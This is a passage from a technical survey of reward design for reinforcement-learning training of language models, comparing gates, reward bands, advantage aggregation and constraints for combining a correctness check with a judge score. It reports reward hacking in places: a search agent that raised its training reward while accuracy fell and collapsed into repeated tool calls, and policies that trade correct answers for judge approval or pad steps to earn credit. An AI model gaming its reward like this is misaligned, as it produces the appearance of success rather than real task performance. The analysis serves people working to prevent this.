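In a chain, each success makes the next payment available. *StructReward* (2026), which also covers reasoning about images, uses this form:

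reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × right + 0.75 × right × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

A right answer receives a reward of 0.25 and becomes eligible for a further reward based on how well its reasoning steps match a reference solution. If some steps match, the policy can also receive a small reward for a final step that agrees with the stated answer. A right answer whose steps don't match still receives 0.25, whereas a pure product of the two scores would give it zero.

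### Gates that open gradually

A hard gate gives an almost-right answer the same reward as a completely wrong one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a smoother version, built after a weighted sum failed on a 4-billion-parameter search agent. The sum combined correctness with credit for using retrieved text and penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Around step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly. By step 1,000, the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, but accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. It collapsed again after Verma doubled the maximum response length, which counts against cut-off answers as the cause.

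The replacement uses F1, a measure of word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × extras

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1, and "extras" stands for the credits and penalties for search behaviour. The gate, F1 × σ(F1), is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match.

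Verma argues that a hard gate makes the reward jump at the boundary and destabilises the updates, while the smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. That is not a strong reason to prefer the smooth gate under GRPO, which never differentiates the reward and uses only the differences between answers' rewards. The smooth gate is useful because F1 gives partial credit. If the checker returns only 0 or 1, the gate can only be 0 or 0.73, and the formula becomes an ordinary conditional bonus with λ = 0.73. A developer who wants a gradual gate therefore needs a checker that can measure partial success.

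The formula also switches off the penalties when the answer is completely wrong. An agent that gets an F1 of 0 after twenty pointless searches is penalized no more than one that stopped after two. In later advice on web agents, Verma always keeps the penalties for unsafe actions, malformed calls and loops active, and gates only extras such as efficiency.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, but the supporting experiments are uneven. Four comparisons of the reward and training set-up reached a conclusion:

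- With F1 alone, the agent collapsed into repeated tool calls, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600.
- The ungated sum kept running but declined.
- The gated reward without Clip-Cov, a technique for keeping the policy's outputs varied, kept running but became erratic.
- A gate with a constant value, which did not respond to correctness, did worst of the four.

The tests of individual components were unfinished. The run without the credit for using retrieved text ran out of memory at about step 618. Verma paused the run without the search-cost penalty at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not yet started. The results therefore provide more evidence about gating as a whole than about which of these components are worth including.

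The final accuracy is also uncertain. Two evaluations of the best gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma leaves the conflict unresolved. The ungated agent's early accuracy of 26.8% falls between the two.

Another way to soften a gate is to give some credit after a failure. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) multiplies the credit for intermediate work by 1 if the final answer is right and by 0.25 if it is wrong. A separate, larger reward for the right answer keeps correct solutions ahead. Without that reward, the same multipliers give the revenue group rewards of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, so C ranks above D but below B.

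When every answer fails, the leak's factor of 0.25 cancels, like the weight in a sum, and the judge's preferences drive the update at full strength. Leaking credit is therefore safer when programs verify the intermediate work, as they largely do in that method, than when the credit depends on a judge's impression.

Tu and colleagues compared three versions of their proof reward. The model trained with a hard gate solved 45.65% of test problems, compared with 41.30% for a soft gate that gave wrong proofs some reward and 39.13% for a plain weighted sum. Without the gate, the judge gave 34.2% of incorrect proofs a reasoning score of at least 3 out of 5. These results favour the hard gate over Verma's advice, but the test set has only 46 problems, of which the three versions solved 21, 19 and 18. A judge also decided whether each proof was correct, so the check was less independent of the quality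 score than a program's check would be.

### When every answer fails

The main drawback of a hard gate appears on difficult prompts. When every answer in a group fails the check, the policy learns nothing from that group, just as it would with the check alone, even though the judge's scores could have distinguished the answers.

*DiffGate* (2026) reports that training GRPO with 4 answers per prompt instead of 16 lowered scores by an average of 1.9 points across four settings, and by 3.3 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on maths. Small groups also give a noisier estimate of the mean, so groups without a pass may not explain the whole drop. Groups without a pass are most common at the start of training, when the policy most needs guidance. Verma therefore recommends the gate as a fix for reward hacking but warns that it can make a cold start worse.

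One reply is to pay failing answers for progress that a program can verify. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write fast programs. Their starting model produced a correct program on only 11.1% of test tasks. With eight answers per prompt, even a uniform pass rate of 11.1% would leave 39% of groups without a correct program, and uneven difficulty would raise that share. Their reward therefore rises in steps:

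| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the response | −0.05 |
| Program does not compile | 0 |
| Program compiles but crashes | 0.05 |
| Program runs but gives the wrong output | 0.10 |
| Program is correct | At least 0.15, and more if it is fast |

For correct programs, the speed part measures how far the answer closes the gap between a basic program and an expert's program, with small bonuses for beating either one. The floor of 0.15 means a slow correct program still outranks every failure. After training, the model solved 54.6% of the tasks. That figure reflects the whole method, so it doesn't show how much rewarding partial progress helped.

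The gaps between the steps need to be chosen carefully. *Option-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar ladder for code that calls unfamiliar software libraries, but gives a reward of 0.7 for output of the right type and 1.0 for passing the tests. It adds a quality bonus outside the ladder, so a program that fails the tests can receive the bonus too. No ladder helps if all the answers stop on the same step. *RLVP* (2026) makes this point about progress rewards for agents, which help only once the policy starts reaching states in which some attempts get further than others.

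*VeriGate* (2026) uses a second signal only when the check can't separate the answers in a group. If some answers pass and others fail, the check alone determines the advantages, so the second signal can't conflict with it. If every answer fails, the advantages come from a model that scores individual reasoning steps. On the hardest prompts, the policy therefore learns entirely from that model's scores, which carries the same risk as a weighted sum.

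Warm-up training addresses the problem before the gate is introduced. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) spent 100 steps rewarding programs for each test they passed, then switched to a reward for passing all the tests. On one set of programming problems that the starting model rarely solved, this produced faster and steadier improvement than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), a report on a small general-purpose model, also starts code training by rewarding the fraction of tests passed. Once the policy can reliably solve problems, a second stage adds a reward for efficient algorithms, which only programs that pass every test can earn. Supervised training on worked examples can serve the same purpose. Shu and colleagues used 400,000 such examples before starting reinforcement learning.

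The developer can also make the prompts easier. Shu and colleagues removed questions that were trivial or unsolvable for their model, which keeps passes and fails mixed within groups but also means the policy never practises on the hardest questions. Tu and colleagues kept the hard problems and added hints. Each of their problems has three linked parts, and during training the prompt included solutions to the first two while the policy worked on the third. When tested without hints, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 34.8% of the problems after training with hints written by another model, compared with 19.6% after GRPO training without hints. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is about 4 to 26 points. Hints taken from unrelated problems gave almost no improvement, so the gain came from help with the problem at hand rather than from a longer prompt.

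## Check-first orderings, where the judge ranks only within pass and fail

A check-first ordering ranks every passing answer above every failing one and uses the judge's scores only to rank answers with the same check result. Unlike a hard gate, it keeps the judge's scores for failing answers. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. For the revenue question, the order is A, B, C, D.

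Some rewards are called lexicographic but aren't. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas and uses this term for its reward, which has five primary and four secondary yes/no items. An idea that meets at least four primary items gets one point for each primary item it meets and none for secondary items. Any other idea gets one point for every item it meets, primary or secondary. An idea that meets all nine items therefore gets 5 points, while one that meets only three primary items and all four secondary ones gets 7. Giving 5 points for each primary item and 1 for each secondary item would fix this, because all four secondary items together would add less than one primary item.

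### Ranking policies instead of answers

Even a reward that orders answers correctly may not put the pass rate first. Training raises the average reward, and a policy can raise that average by passing slightly less often but writing better answers when it does pass. This can happen, for example, when a passing answer earns 0.95 + 0.1 × judge score and failing answers earn 0 on average.

| Policy | Pass rate (p) | Quality among passes (q) | Average reward |
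|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.80 × 1.04 = 0.832 |
| Reliable | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.82 × 1.00 = 0.820 |

Training favours the polished policy even though it fails more often and every pass earns more than every fail. Training would continue to favour it until its pass rate fell to about 0.79.

A pass here earns between 0.95 and 1.05, so better quality can make up for losing at most 9.5% of the passes. Narrowing the range to between 0.99 and 1.01 would lower that limit to about 2%.

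A lexicographic order over policies rules the exchange out. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines this order in stages. The first stage keeps every policy whose average first reward is within a tolerance ε of the best attainable. From those, the second stage keeps the policies with the best average second reward, again within a tolerance if there are further rewards. If the two policies in the table were the only options, a tolerance of 0 on the pass rate would select the reliable one. A tolerance of 0.03 would keep both in the first stage, and the second stage would select the polished one for its higher quality.

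Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a fixed threshold, above which further improvement in the first objective doesn't count. In their example of planning a journey, a tolerance allows a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible, while a threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes. With a threshold of 0.80 on the pass rate, both policies in the table qualify and the polished one wins, but at 0.81 only the reliable one qualifies. A threshold is easier to state, but the developer may choose one that no policy can reach. A tolerance avoids this because it is relative to the best attainable pass rate, but training has to find that rate first.

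Recent methods build the priority order into the training update. *LPPG-RL* (2025) keeps each higher-priority objective within a tolerance of its earlier best value while improving the next one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on corrections from several specialist models, and modifies a specialist's correction whenever it opposes one from a higher-priority specialist.

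Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms in simulated environments rather than on language models, but two results show what strict priority can lead to. In a grid world with unsafe squares, one of their algorithms was the safest of all those tested but never obtained any reward. In a simulation of driving through a busy intersection, every algorithm crashed about as often as a random driver, but the lexicographic ones still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. This behavior is less reassuring when the second objective is a judge's score, because if a policy cannot raise its pass rate, training would then optimize it for whatever the judge prefers.

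### Two bands of reward

Tao and colleagues order answers, not policies. Their method, HERO, first splits each group into passing and failing answers. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately in each class, so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled score s sets the answer's place within a narrow band:

reward for a fail = −α + 2α × s

reward for a pass = (1 − β) + 2β × s

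The half-widths α and β control how far the second signal can move a reward. The table applies the formulas to the revenue group, with the judge in place of the reward model and the same half-width for both bands.

| Answer | Check | Judge | Reward, half-width 0.05 | Advantage, half-width 0.05 | Reward, half-width 0.20 | Advantage, half-width 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1.05 | +1.09 | 1.20 | +1.30 |
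| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | +0.90 | 0.80 | +0.56 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −1.09 | −0.20 | −1.30 |

Both versions encourage B and discourage C. They also discourage C less than D, which a gate cannot do. With the narrow band, the advantages stay close to the +1 and −1 that training on the check alone would give.

Rescaling within each class discards the size of the judge's preferences. If the judge had given A 0.41 and B 0.40, A would still get 1.05 and B 0.95, even though such a small difference is probably noise. Larger groups reduce this problem, because more answers fall between the two ends of the band. Tao and colleagues used groups of 8 and 16. When only one answer passes, its score is both the highest and the lowest in its class, so the formula gives it 0.95, the bottom of the passing band. That does little harm, since every failing answer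 still gets far less.

The rescaling doesn't stop the policy from accepting a lower pass rate in return for higher judge scores. Suppose one style of answer passes 80% of the time and usually reaches the top of the passing band, while another passes 82% of the time but usually lands at the bottom. They earn about 0.84 and 0.78 on average, so training still favours the first style, even though it fails more often.

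When every answer to a prompt fails, the band's width cancels, just as the judge's weight does in a weighted sum. The ordering therefore keeps passing answers above failing ones but does not weaken the judge's influence on prompts that the policy never solves.

### How well the bands worked

Tao and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, on mathematics problems. Each run used one of three sets of 2,000 problems: one with answers the checker could verify easily, one with answers in formats it handled badly, and one with 1,000 problems of each kind. The second signal came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained for mathematics.

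The easy tests in the table are four benchmarks whose answers a program can check. The hard tests are HardVerify-Math and a set of textbook questions, for which a language model compared final answers with the reference answers. All figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Training problems | Easy tests: reward model only | Easy tests: check only | Easy tests: HERO | Hard tests: reward model only | Hard tests: check only | Hard tests: HERO |
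|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Easy to verify | 38.1 | 37.6 | 40.1 | 28.7 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Hard to verify | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.0 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Mixed | 35.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

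HERO has the highest average in all twelve comparisons, but it does not have the top score on a few individual tests. On HardVerify-Math, for example, the OctoThinker model trained on easy-to-verify problems scored 28.4 with HERO and 31.6 with the check alone.

The smallest gains came when Qwen3-4B trained on hard-to-verify problems. Training on the check alone left the model slightly worse on the easy tests than it had been before reinforcement learning (47.4 against 48.2). HERO reached 56.8, but the reward model alone reached 55.1, so adding a check that often fails helped little. Tao and colleagues selected training problems for which a generated answer had failed the checker. Some of those answers were presumably just wrong, so the training set doesn't purely test difficult formats.

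The most useful comparison for deciding how to merge the signals is with plain blends of the same check and reward model. All these runs trained Qwen3-4B on easy-to-verify problems.

| Reward | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Check only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Blend, 0.1 on the check | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Blend, 0.5 on the check | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Blend, 0.9 on the check | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without its prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
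| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

No blend of the check and the reward model's score did much better than the check alone. Unlike the blends, HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. HERO without these weights is therefore the fairer comparison, and it still beat the best blend by 2.1 points on the easy tests and 8.0 on HardVerify-Math. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, so each score on it has a standard error of about three points.

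HERO also outperformed training with a more flexible checker. Tao and colleagues replaced the program with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model that gave pass/fail verdicts. The trained policy scored 58.1 on the easy tests and 62.5 on the two hard tests together, compared with 62.0 and 66.3 for HERO. Enlarging HERO's reward model from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters made little difference. The easy-test average rose to 62.8 and the HardVerify-Math score fell to 71.4.

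The best band width depended on the problems. A half-width of 0.05 worked best on problems that the checker could verify reliably. On mixed problems, where the checker rejected more answers, 0.1 or 0.2 worked better, and even wider bands did slightly worse. A wide band also lets the policy give up more passes in exchange for quality. At a half-width of 0.2, a pass earns between 0.8 and 1.2, so better quality could in principle make up for losing a third of the passes.

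Grading the failures mattered more than grading the passes. When Tao and colleagues used the band only for failing answers and gave every pass the same reward, the easy-test score rose from 59.4 to 61.4 and the hard-test score from 62.2 to 68.4. They don't name the baseline for these gains, but it is probably the version that grades only passes. If so, the experiment is close to a comparison with a conditional bonus. It suggests that a gate discards the more useful part of the second signal, at least when the reward model was built for the task and some of the answers the check rejects are correct.

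### Protecting the check's advantage

Another way to put the check first is to combine advantages instead of rewards. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, do this with a method they call PAPO. They compute a separate advantage for each signal, here A₁ for the check and A₂ for the judge, and combine them according to whether their signs agree:

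signs agree: A = A₁ + αA₂

signs conflict: A = A₁ × (1 − tanh(α|A₂| / |A₁|))

Here α sets the strength of the second signal and is unrelated to HERO's half-width. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so a conflicting judge can shrink the check's advantage almost to zero but cannot reverse it. The table compares this rule with a plain sum of the advantages at α = 2.

| Answer | Check's advantage | Judge's advantage | Plain sum | PAPO |
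|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +1.14 | +3.27 | +3.27 |
| B | +1.00 | −0.61 | −0.22 | +0.16 |
| C | −1.00 | +0.79 | +0.57 | −0.08 |
| D | −1.00 | −1.31 | −3.62 | −3.62 |

The plain sum gives the wrong answer C a positive advantage and the right answer B a negative one. PAPO ranks B above C, although B's advantage is only slightly positive. PAPO then centres and rescales the advantages within the group, which can change the sign of a small advantage but not the order of the answers.

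The guarantee covers only answers for which the check's advantage, A₁, is not zero. If every answer to a prompt fails, A₁ is zero for all of them, the formula treats the signs as agreeing, and the second signal determines the whole update. PAPO therefore behaves like HERO on these prompts.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The first signal was whether the answer was correct, and the second was whether the response was at most 8,000 tokens long. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

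| Training | Accuracy | Responses within 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 51.0 | 81.2 |
| PAPO | 59.9 | 87.6 |

Adding the rewards made responses shorter but lowered accuracy, while PAPO improved both length and accuracy. Some of the benchmarks are very small, including two with 30 problems each, but accuracy also rose on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, from 84.4 with GRPO to 89.8 with PAPO. On a tool-use benchmark where the second signal rewarded fewer tool calls, PAPO raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.9 with the same average number of calls.

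In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a reward for brevity dominated training on groups without a correct answer and ruined the policy. PAPO could fail in the same way, but its experiments made this less likely because Qwen3-8B already solved about half the test problems before training and the 8,000-token limit left plenty of room for working. A weaker model or a tighter limit would be a harder test. The results also don't show how well PAPO would work with a noisy judge.

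### A second signal only for groups that fail

*VeriGate* uses its second signal only when every answer in a group fails, a tighter restriction than in HERO or PAPO. It never grades passing answers, so A and B are reinforced equally, and a group where every answer passes gives the policy no update from the reward. Groups with no passing answer are common. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in these experiments failed every attempt at 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems. After one epoch of GRPO, the figure was still 39.9%.

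A process reward model scores the reasoning steps. A step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so a step gets more credit when the steps after it score well. *VeriGate* then subtracts the average credit over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in the step.

This normalization removes any benefit from raising all the credits for a prompt by the same amount or multiplying them by the same factor. An answer can still game the score by adding steps, because the credits are sums of positive scores.

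The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Check only, Dr. GRPO (a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO) | 26.6 |
| One process score per answer, on every prompt | 10.0 |
| One process score per answer, only when every answer fails | 26.7 |
| Step-by-step credit, on every prompt | 21.7 |
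| Step-by-step credit, only when every answer fails (*VeriGate*) | 27.8 |

Restricting the process reward model to groups without a pass made the largest difference, raising accuracy by 16.7 points when the model gave one score per answer and by 6.1 points with step-by-step credit. With the restriction in place, step-by-step credit added only about a point. The gain over the check alone was also modest, at 3.0 points over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO.

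For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0 with GRPO to 43.6. *VeriGate* reports these gains as about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, but those figures are averages of the relative improvement on each benchmark. On the 30-problem AIME test, for example, the larger model's accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, which counts as a 50% improvement but is only one more correct answer.

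In another experiment, the smaller model trained only on 2,969 MATH prompts for which all its answers were still wrong after an epoch of GRPO. *VeriGate* averaged 24.7 on the benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 14.9. The share of correct answers on the training prompts stayed close to zero, so the better benchmark scores did not come from learning to solve those prompts. The process scores may have taught reasoning habits that helped on easier problems.

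*VeriGate* also tested a blend that used both signals on every prompt, adding λ × check to the score of every step, with λ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Raising λ brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy, particularly on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and AMC (competition problems). This blend rewards a pass at every step, so a long correct answer can receive more reward than a short one. The result is therefore weaker evidence against an ordinary weighted sum, which rewards a pass once per answer.

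### Requiring a minimum pass rate

The methods so far rank answers within a group. A developer who cares about the policy's overall pass rate can set a requirement for it directly and maximise the judge's average score subject to that requirement:

maximise the average judge score, subject to pass rate ≥ c

This is a constrained optimization problem. It corresponds to Tercan and Prabhu's threshold when at least one policy can meet the requirement. If a developer has several checks in order of importance, they suggest adding the requirements one at a time until no policy can meet them all.

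The usual way to solve such a problem turns the requirement into part of the reward:

reward = judge score + λ × (check − c)

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises it while the pass rate is below c and lowers it, though never below 0, while the pass rate is above c. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also subtracts c, so a constrained reward with a positive average has met its requirement. The constant λc has no effect in GRPO because it is the same for every answer. This leaves a weighted sum in which the check's weight, λ/(1 + λ), changes during training.

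Reversals can therefore return. In the revenue group, C outranks B whenever λ is below 0.4, the gap between their judge scores. Suppose the requirement is 80% and the policy passes 90% of the time. The requirement in effect treats the extra passes as worthless, so training will lower λ. If λ falls below 0.4, training will favour C's wrong answer over B's right one until the pass rate drops back towards 80%. The requirement also applies to the average over all prompts, so a policy can meet it by passing easy prompts and neglecting hard ones.

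The main advantage is that the developer chooses a pass rate instead of a weight. "At least 95% of revenue figures must be right" is easier to justify than a weight of 0.6. But the developer must know what pass rate is attainable, as Skalse and colleagues point out. If the required rate is out of reach, λ keeps rising and the judge's influence shrinks wherever some answers pass the check and others fail.

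*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2026) maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen minimums, and learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2024) uses constraints to stop the policy from pushing a reward model's score past the point where it is a useful guide to quality. Its Lagrange multipliers act as weights that adjust during training. A developer could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum pass rate and capping the judge's score.

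Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, set the strictest possible requirement. Their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), aims to maximise a reward model's score while every answer passes every check. The checks can be programs or language models that return pass/fail verdicts. Xu and colleagues avoid Lagrange multipliers, which need careful tuning, and offer three ways to update the policy:

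- The first converts the reward model's score into an estimated probability that the answer beats a baseline answer, and pays this only if the answer passes.
- The second pairs the highest-scoring pass with the lowest-scoring fail and trains the policy to prefer the former. It skips prompts with no passing answer.
- The third discards failing answers and trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring answer that remains. If none remains, it can use a stored baseline answer that meets the requirements.

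In the revenue group, the second method would pair A with D and the third would imitate A, so neither would use B or C. The first method is a plain gate, although its stated goal is a pass rate of 100%.

Xu and colleagues prove that the gate achieves this goal under certain assumptions, including that the best policy always passes. On difficult tasks, there may be no achievable policy that always passes, and the gate then lets a policy give up many more passes for the same gain in quality than HERO's bands do. With the judge's score in place of the estimated probability, the polished policy from the earlier example would earn 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the reliable one 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41. A policy that always passed with a quality of 0.5 would earn only 0.50.

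In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Xu and colleagues report that CGPO improved on PPO by 12.5% on Arena-Hard (a test of difficult user requests), 5% on the coding benchmark HumanEval and 2% on two mathematics benchmarks. PPO's coding performance fell sharply partway through training, while CGPO's continued to improve. CGPO also gives each type of task its own reward model, checks and training settings, so these gains can't be credited to the constraints alone.

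## Which signal the model pursues hardest under each rule

On a single prompt, the average reward under each rule depends on the pass rate (p), the judge's mean score over passing answers (q) and its mean score over failing answers (f). In the revenue group, p is 0.5, q is 0.65 and f is 0.5. A policy can increase its average reward by raising any of the three, and the size of the increase depends on the rule and on which quantity rises.

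### The price of a pass and the price of polish

These are the average rewards:

weighted sum: wp + (1 − w)(pq + (1 − p)f)

plain gate: pq

conditional bonus: p(1 + λq)

bands: p + β(2pq + 2(1 − p)f − 1)

The gate's average reward is a product because failing answers earn nothing, as *Right in the Right Way* shows for its own reward. The formula for the bands uses the judge's score directly, whereas Tao and colleagues rescale it within each group.

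Differentiating each formula gives the rate at which the average reward rises when one quantity rises and the other two stay fixed.

| Rule | Pass rate (p) | Quality among passes (q) | Score of failing answers (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w + (1 − w)(q − f) | (1 − w)p | (1 − w)(1 − p) |
| Plain gate | q | p | 0 |
| Conditional bonus | 1 + λq | λp | 0 |
| Bands, half-width β | 1 + 2β(q − f) | 2βp | 2β(1 − p) |

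The first entry has two parts because turning a fail into a pass adds the check's weight to the reward and also replaces a failing answer's judge score with a passing answer's. If failing answers score much higher than passing ones, the entry can be negative, which means that passing more often lowers the average reward. At w = 0.2, this happens when f exceeds q by more than 0.25.

Under a plain gate, raising the lower of p and q increases the average reward most. Suppose a policy has p = 0.9 and q = 0.3. Raising q by 0.01 adds 0.009 to the average reward, three times the 0.003 added by raising p by the same amount. For a policy with p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, raising p adds six times as much as raising q.

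The next table gives the derivatives for both policies, with f = 0.2. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive constant doesn't change GRPO's updates, so only comparisons within a row matter.

| Rule | p, q and f when p = 0.9, q = 0.3 | p, q and f when p = 0.1, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.05, 0.45 |
| Plain gate | 0.30, 0.90, 0 | 0.60, 0.10, 0 |
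| Conditional bonus, λ = 1 | 1.30, 0.90, 0 | 1.60, 0.10, 0 |
| Bands, half-width 0.05 | 1.01, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.04, 0.01, 0.09 |

When λ is 1 or less, the conditional bonus never gives more reward for quality than for passing. At λ = 2, it would give the first policy 1.8 for quality and 1.6 for passing.

Only the weighted sum and the bands reward a failing answer for getting a higher score from the judge. For the policy that passes 10% of the time, improving the failing answers raises the average reward under the sum nine times as much as improving the passing ones by the same amount. Some habits, such as a confident tone, raise the judge's score for every answer. Each point such a habit adds to the judge's score raises the average reward by 1 − w under a sum, whatever the pass rate, but by only the pass rate p under a gate, which is very small early in training on hard prompts.

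Narrowing the bands shrinks both of the judge's terms in proportion. Without the rescaling, a band is a weighted sum with w = 1/(1 + 2β), where β is the band's half-width, so w is 0.91 when β is 0.05 and 0.71 when β is 0.2.

### A test with code speed

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, varied how much of the reward depended on the second signal. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems. Tests checked each program's correctness, and the second signal was its speed compared with human solutions. Three of their rewards gave wrong programs −1 and correct ones a score that depended on speed, with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0, 0.33 or 0.5. Adding a constant and rescaling turns these into conditional bonuses with λ of 1, about ½ and ⅓, respectively.

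| Reward | Correct (%) | Correct and in the faster half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9 | 20.6 |
| Additive blend, speed as pass/fail | 35.8 | 25.4 |
| Gate, speed as pass/fail | 47.6 | 29.8 |
| Conditional bonus, λ = 1 | 47.6 | 24.3 |
| Conditional bonus, λ = ½ | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Conditional bonus, λ = ⅓ | 46.4 | 21.4 |

As λ fell, the share of fast, correct programs dropped almost to the level of training on correctness alone, which fits the λp entry in the table of derivatives, but correctness did not rise. Chambon and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by its standard deviation, so λ keeps its effect even in groups where every program is correct.

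The additive blend lost about 11 points of correctness because a fast program earned part of the reward even when it was wrong. In a second set-up, which used speed limits instead of rankings, additive blends reached 39.1% and 42.2% correctness, while gated rewards reached 45.7% and 46.6%. A model rewarded only for speed produced no correct programs.

### What the derivatives leave out

The derivatives treat p, q and f as independent, but a real update changes them together. When a policy starts to pass prompts it used to fail, its first passing responses may be weak, so q can fall as p rises.

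GRPO also changes how much each prompt counts. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies all the derivatives for one prompt by roughly the same factor, so their ratios stay about the same, but the factor differs between prompts. For a plain pass/fail check with pass rate p, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO in effect maximises something close to arcsin(√p) instead of p. The slope of that function is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, about 1.7 at 10% or 90%, and about 5 at 99%, so GRPO puts extra weight on prompts that the policy almost always passes or almost always fails.

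More importantly, a derivative measures how much a gain adds to the reward, but not how hard the gain is to find. A point of pass rate may add twice as much reward as a point of judge score and still take a hundred times as many updates to learn.

### Why easy gains come first

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified setting with one prompt and a small set of possible answers that share no features. The update pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage. A mediocre answer that the policy often gives can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent one that it rarely gives.

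Suppose a policy answers the revenue question like A 1% of the time, like C 30% of the time and like D the other 69%. A is right and well explained, C is wrong but well written, and D is wrong and badly written. Under an equally weighted sum, their rewards are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.10, and the average is about 0.20. Before any rescaling, A has an advantage of 0.75 and C has 0.20. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.0075 for A and 0.060 for C. Although A earns more than twice C's reward, C is reinforced about eight times as strongly overall because the policy produces it far more often.

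Under a gate, only A has a positive advantage, so the easier signal doesn't distract the policy. But the gate's signal is much rarer, because about 96% of groups of four would contain no answer like A, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can favor a mediocre answer for arbitrarily long before reaching the best one, if the best one starts out rare enough. In their simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled. When they cut the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. A reward that is less accurate about the mediocre answer can therefore train the policy faster.

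Another test used a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO on prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward was an equally weighted sum that gave 0.5 for each instruction followed. The other was a gate that gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one under the sum but could learn both under the gate. When it followed the two at similar rates at the start, both rewards tended to work.

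The starting rate is not a reliable predictor, however. In some other runs, the model quickly learned both instructions under the sum even though their starting rates were far apart, including where the all-or-nothing reward failed. The gate also needs the untrained model to follow both instructions at least occasionally.

### Correctness against length

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from *GDPO*, a paper by researchers at NVIDIA. They trained models on 40,000 competition-level maths problems with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Each reward was 0 or 1. They compared GRPO on the summed rewards with their method, also called GDPO, which rescales the rewards separately before adding them.

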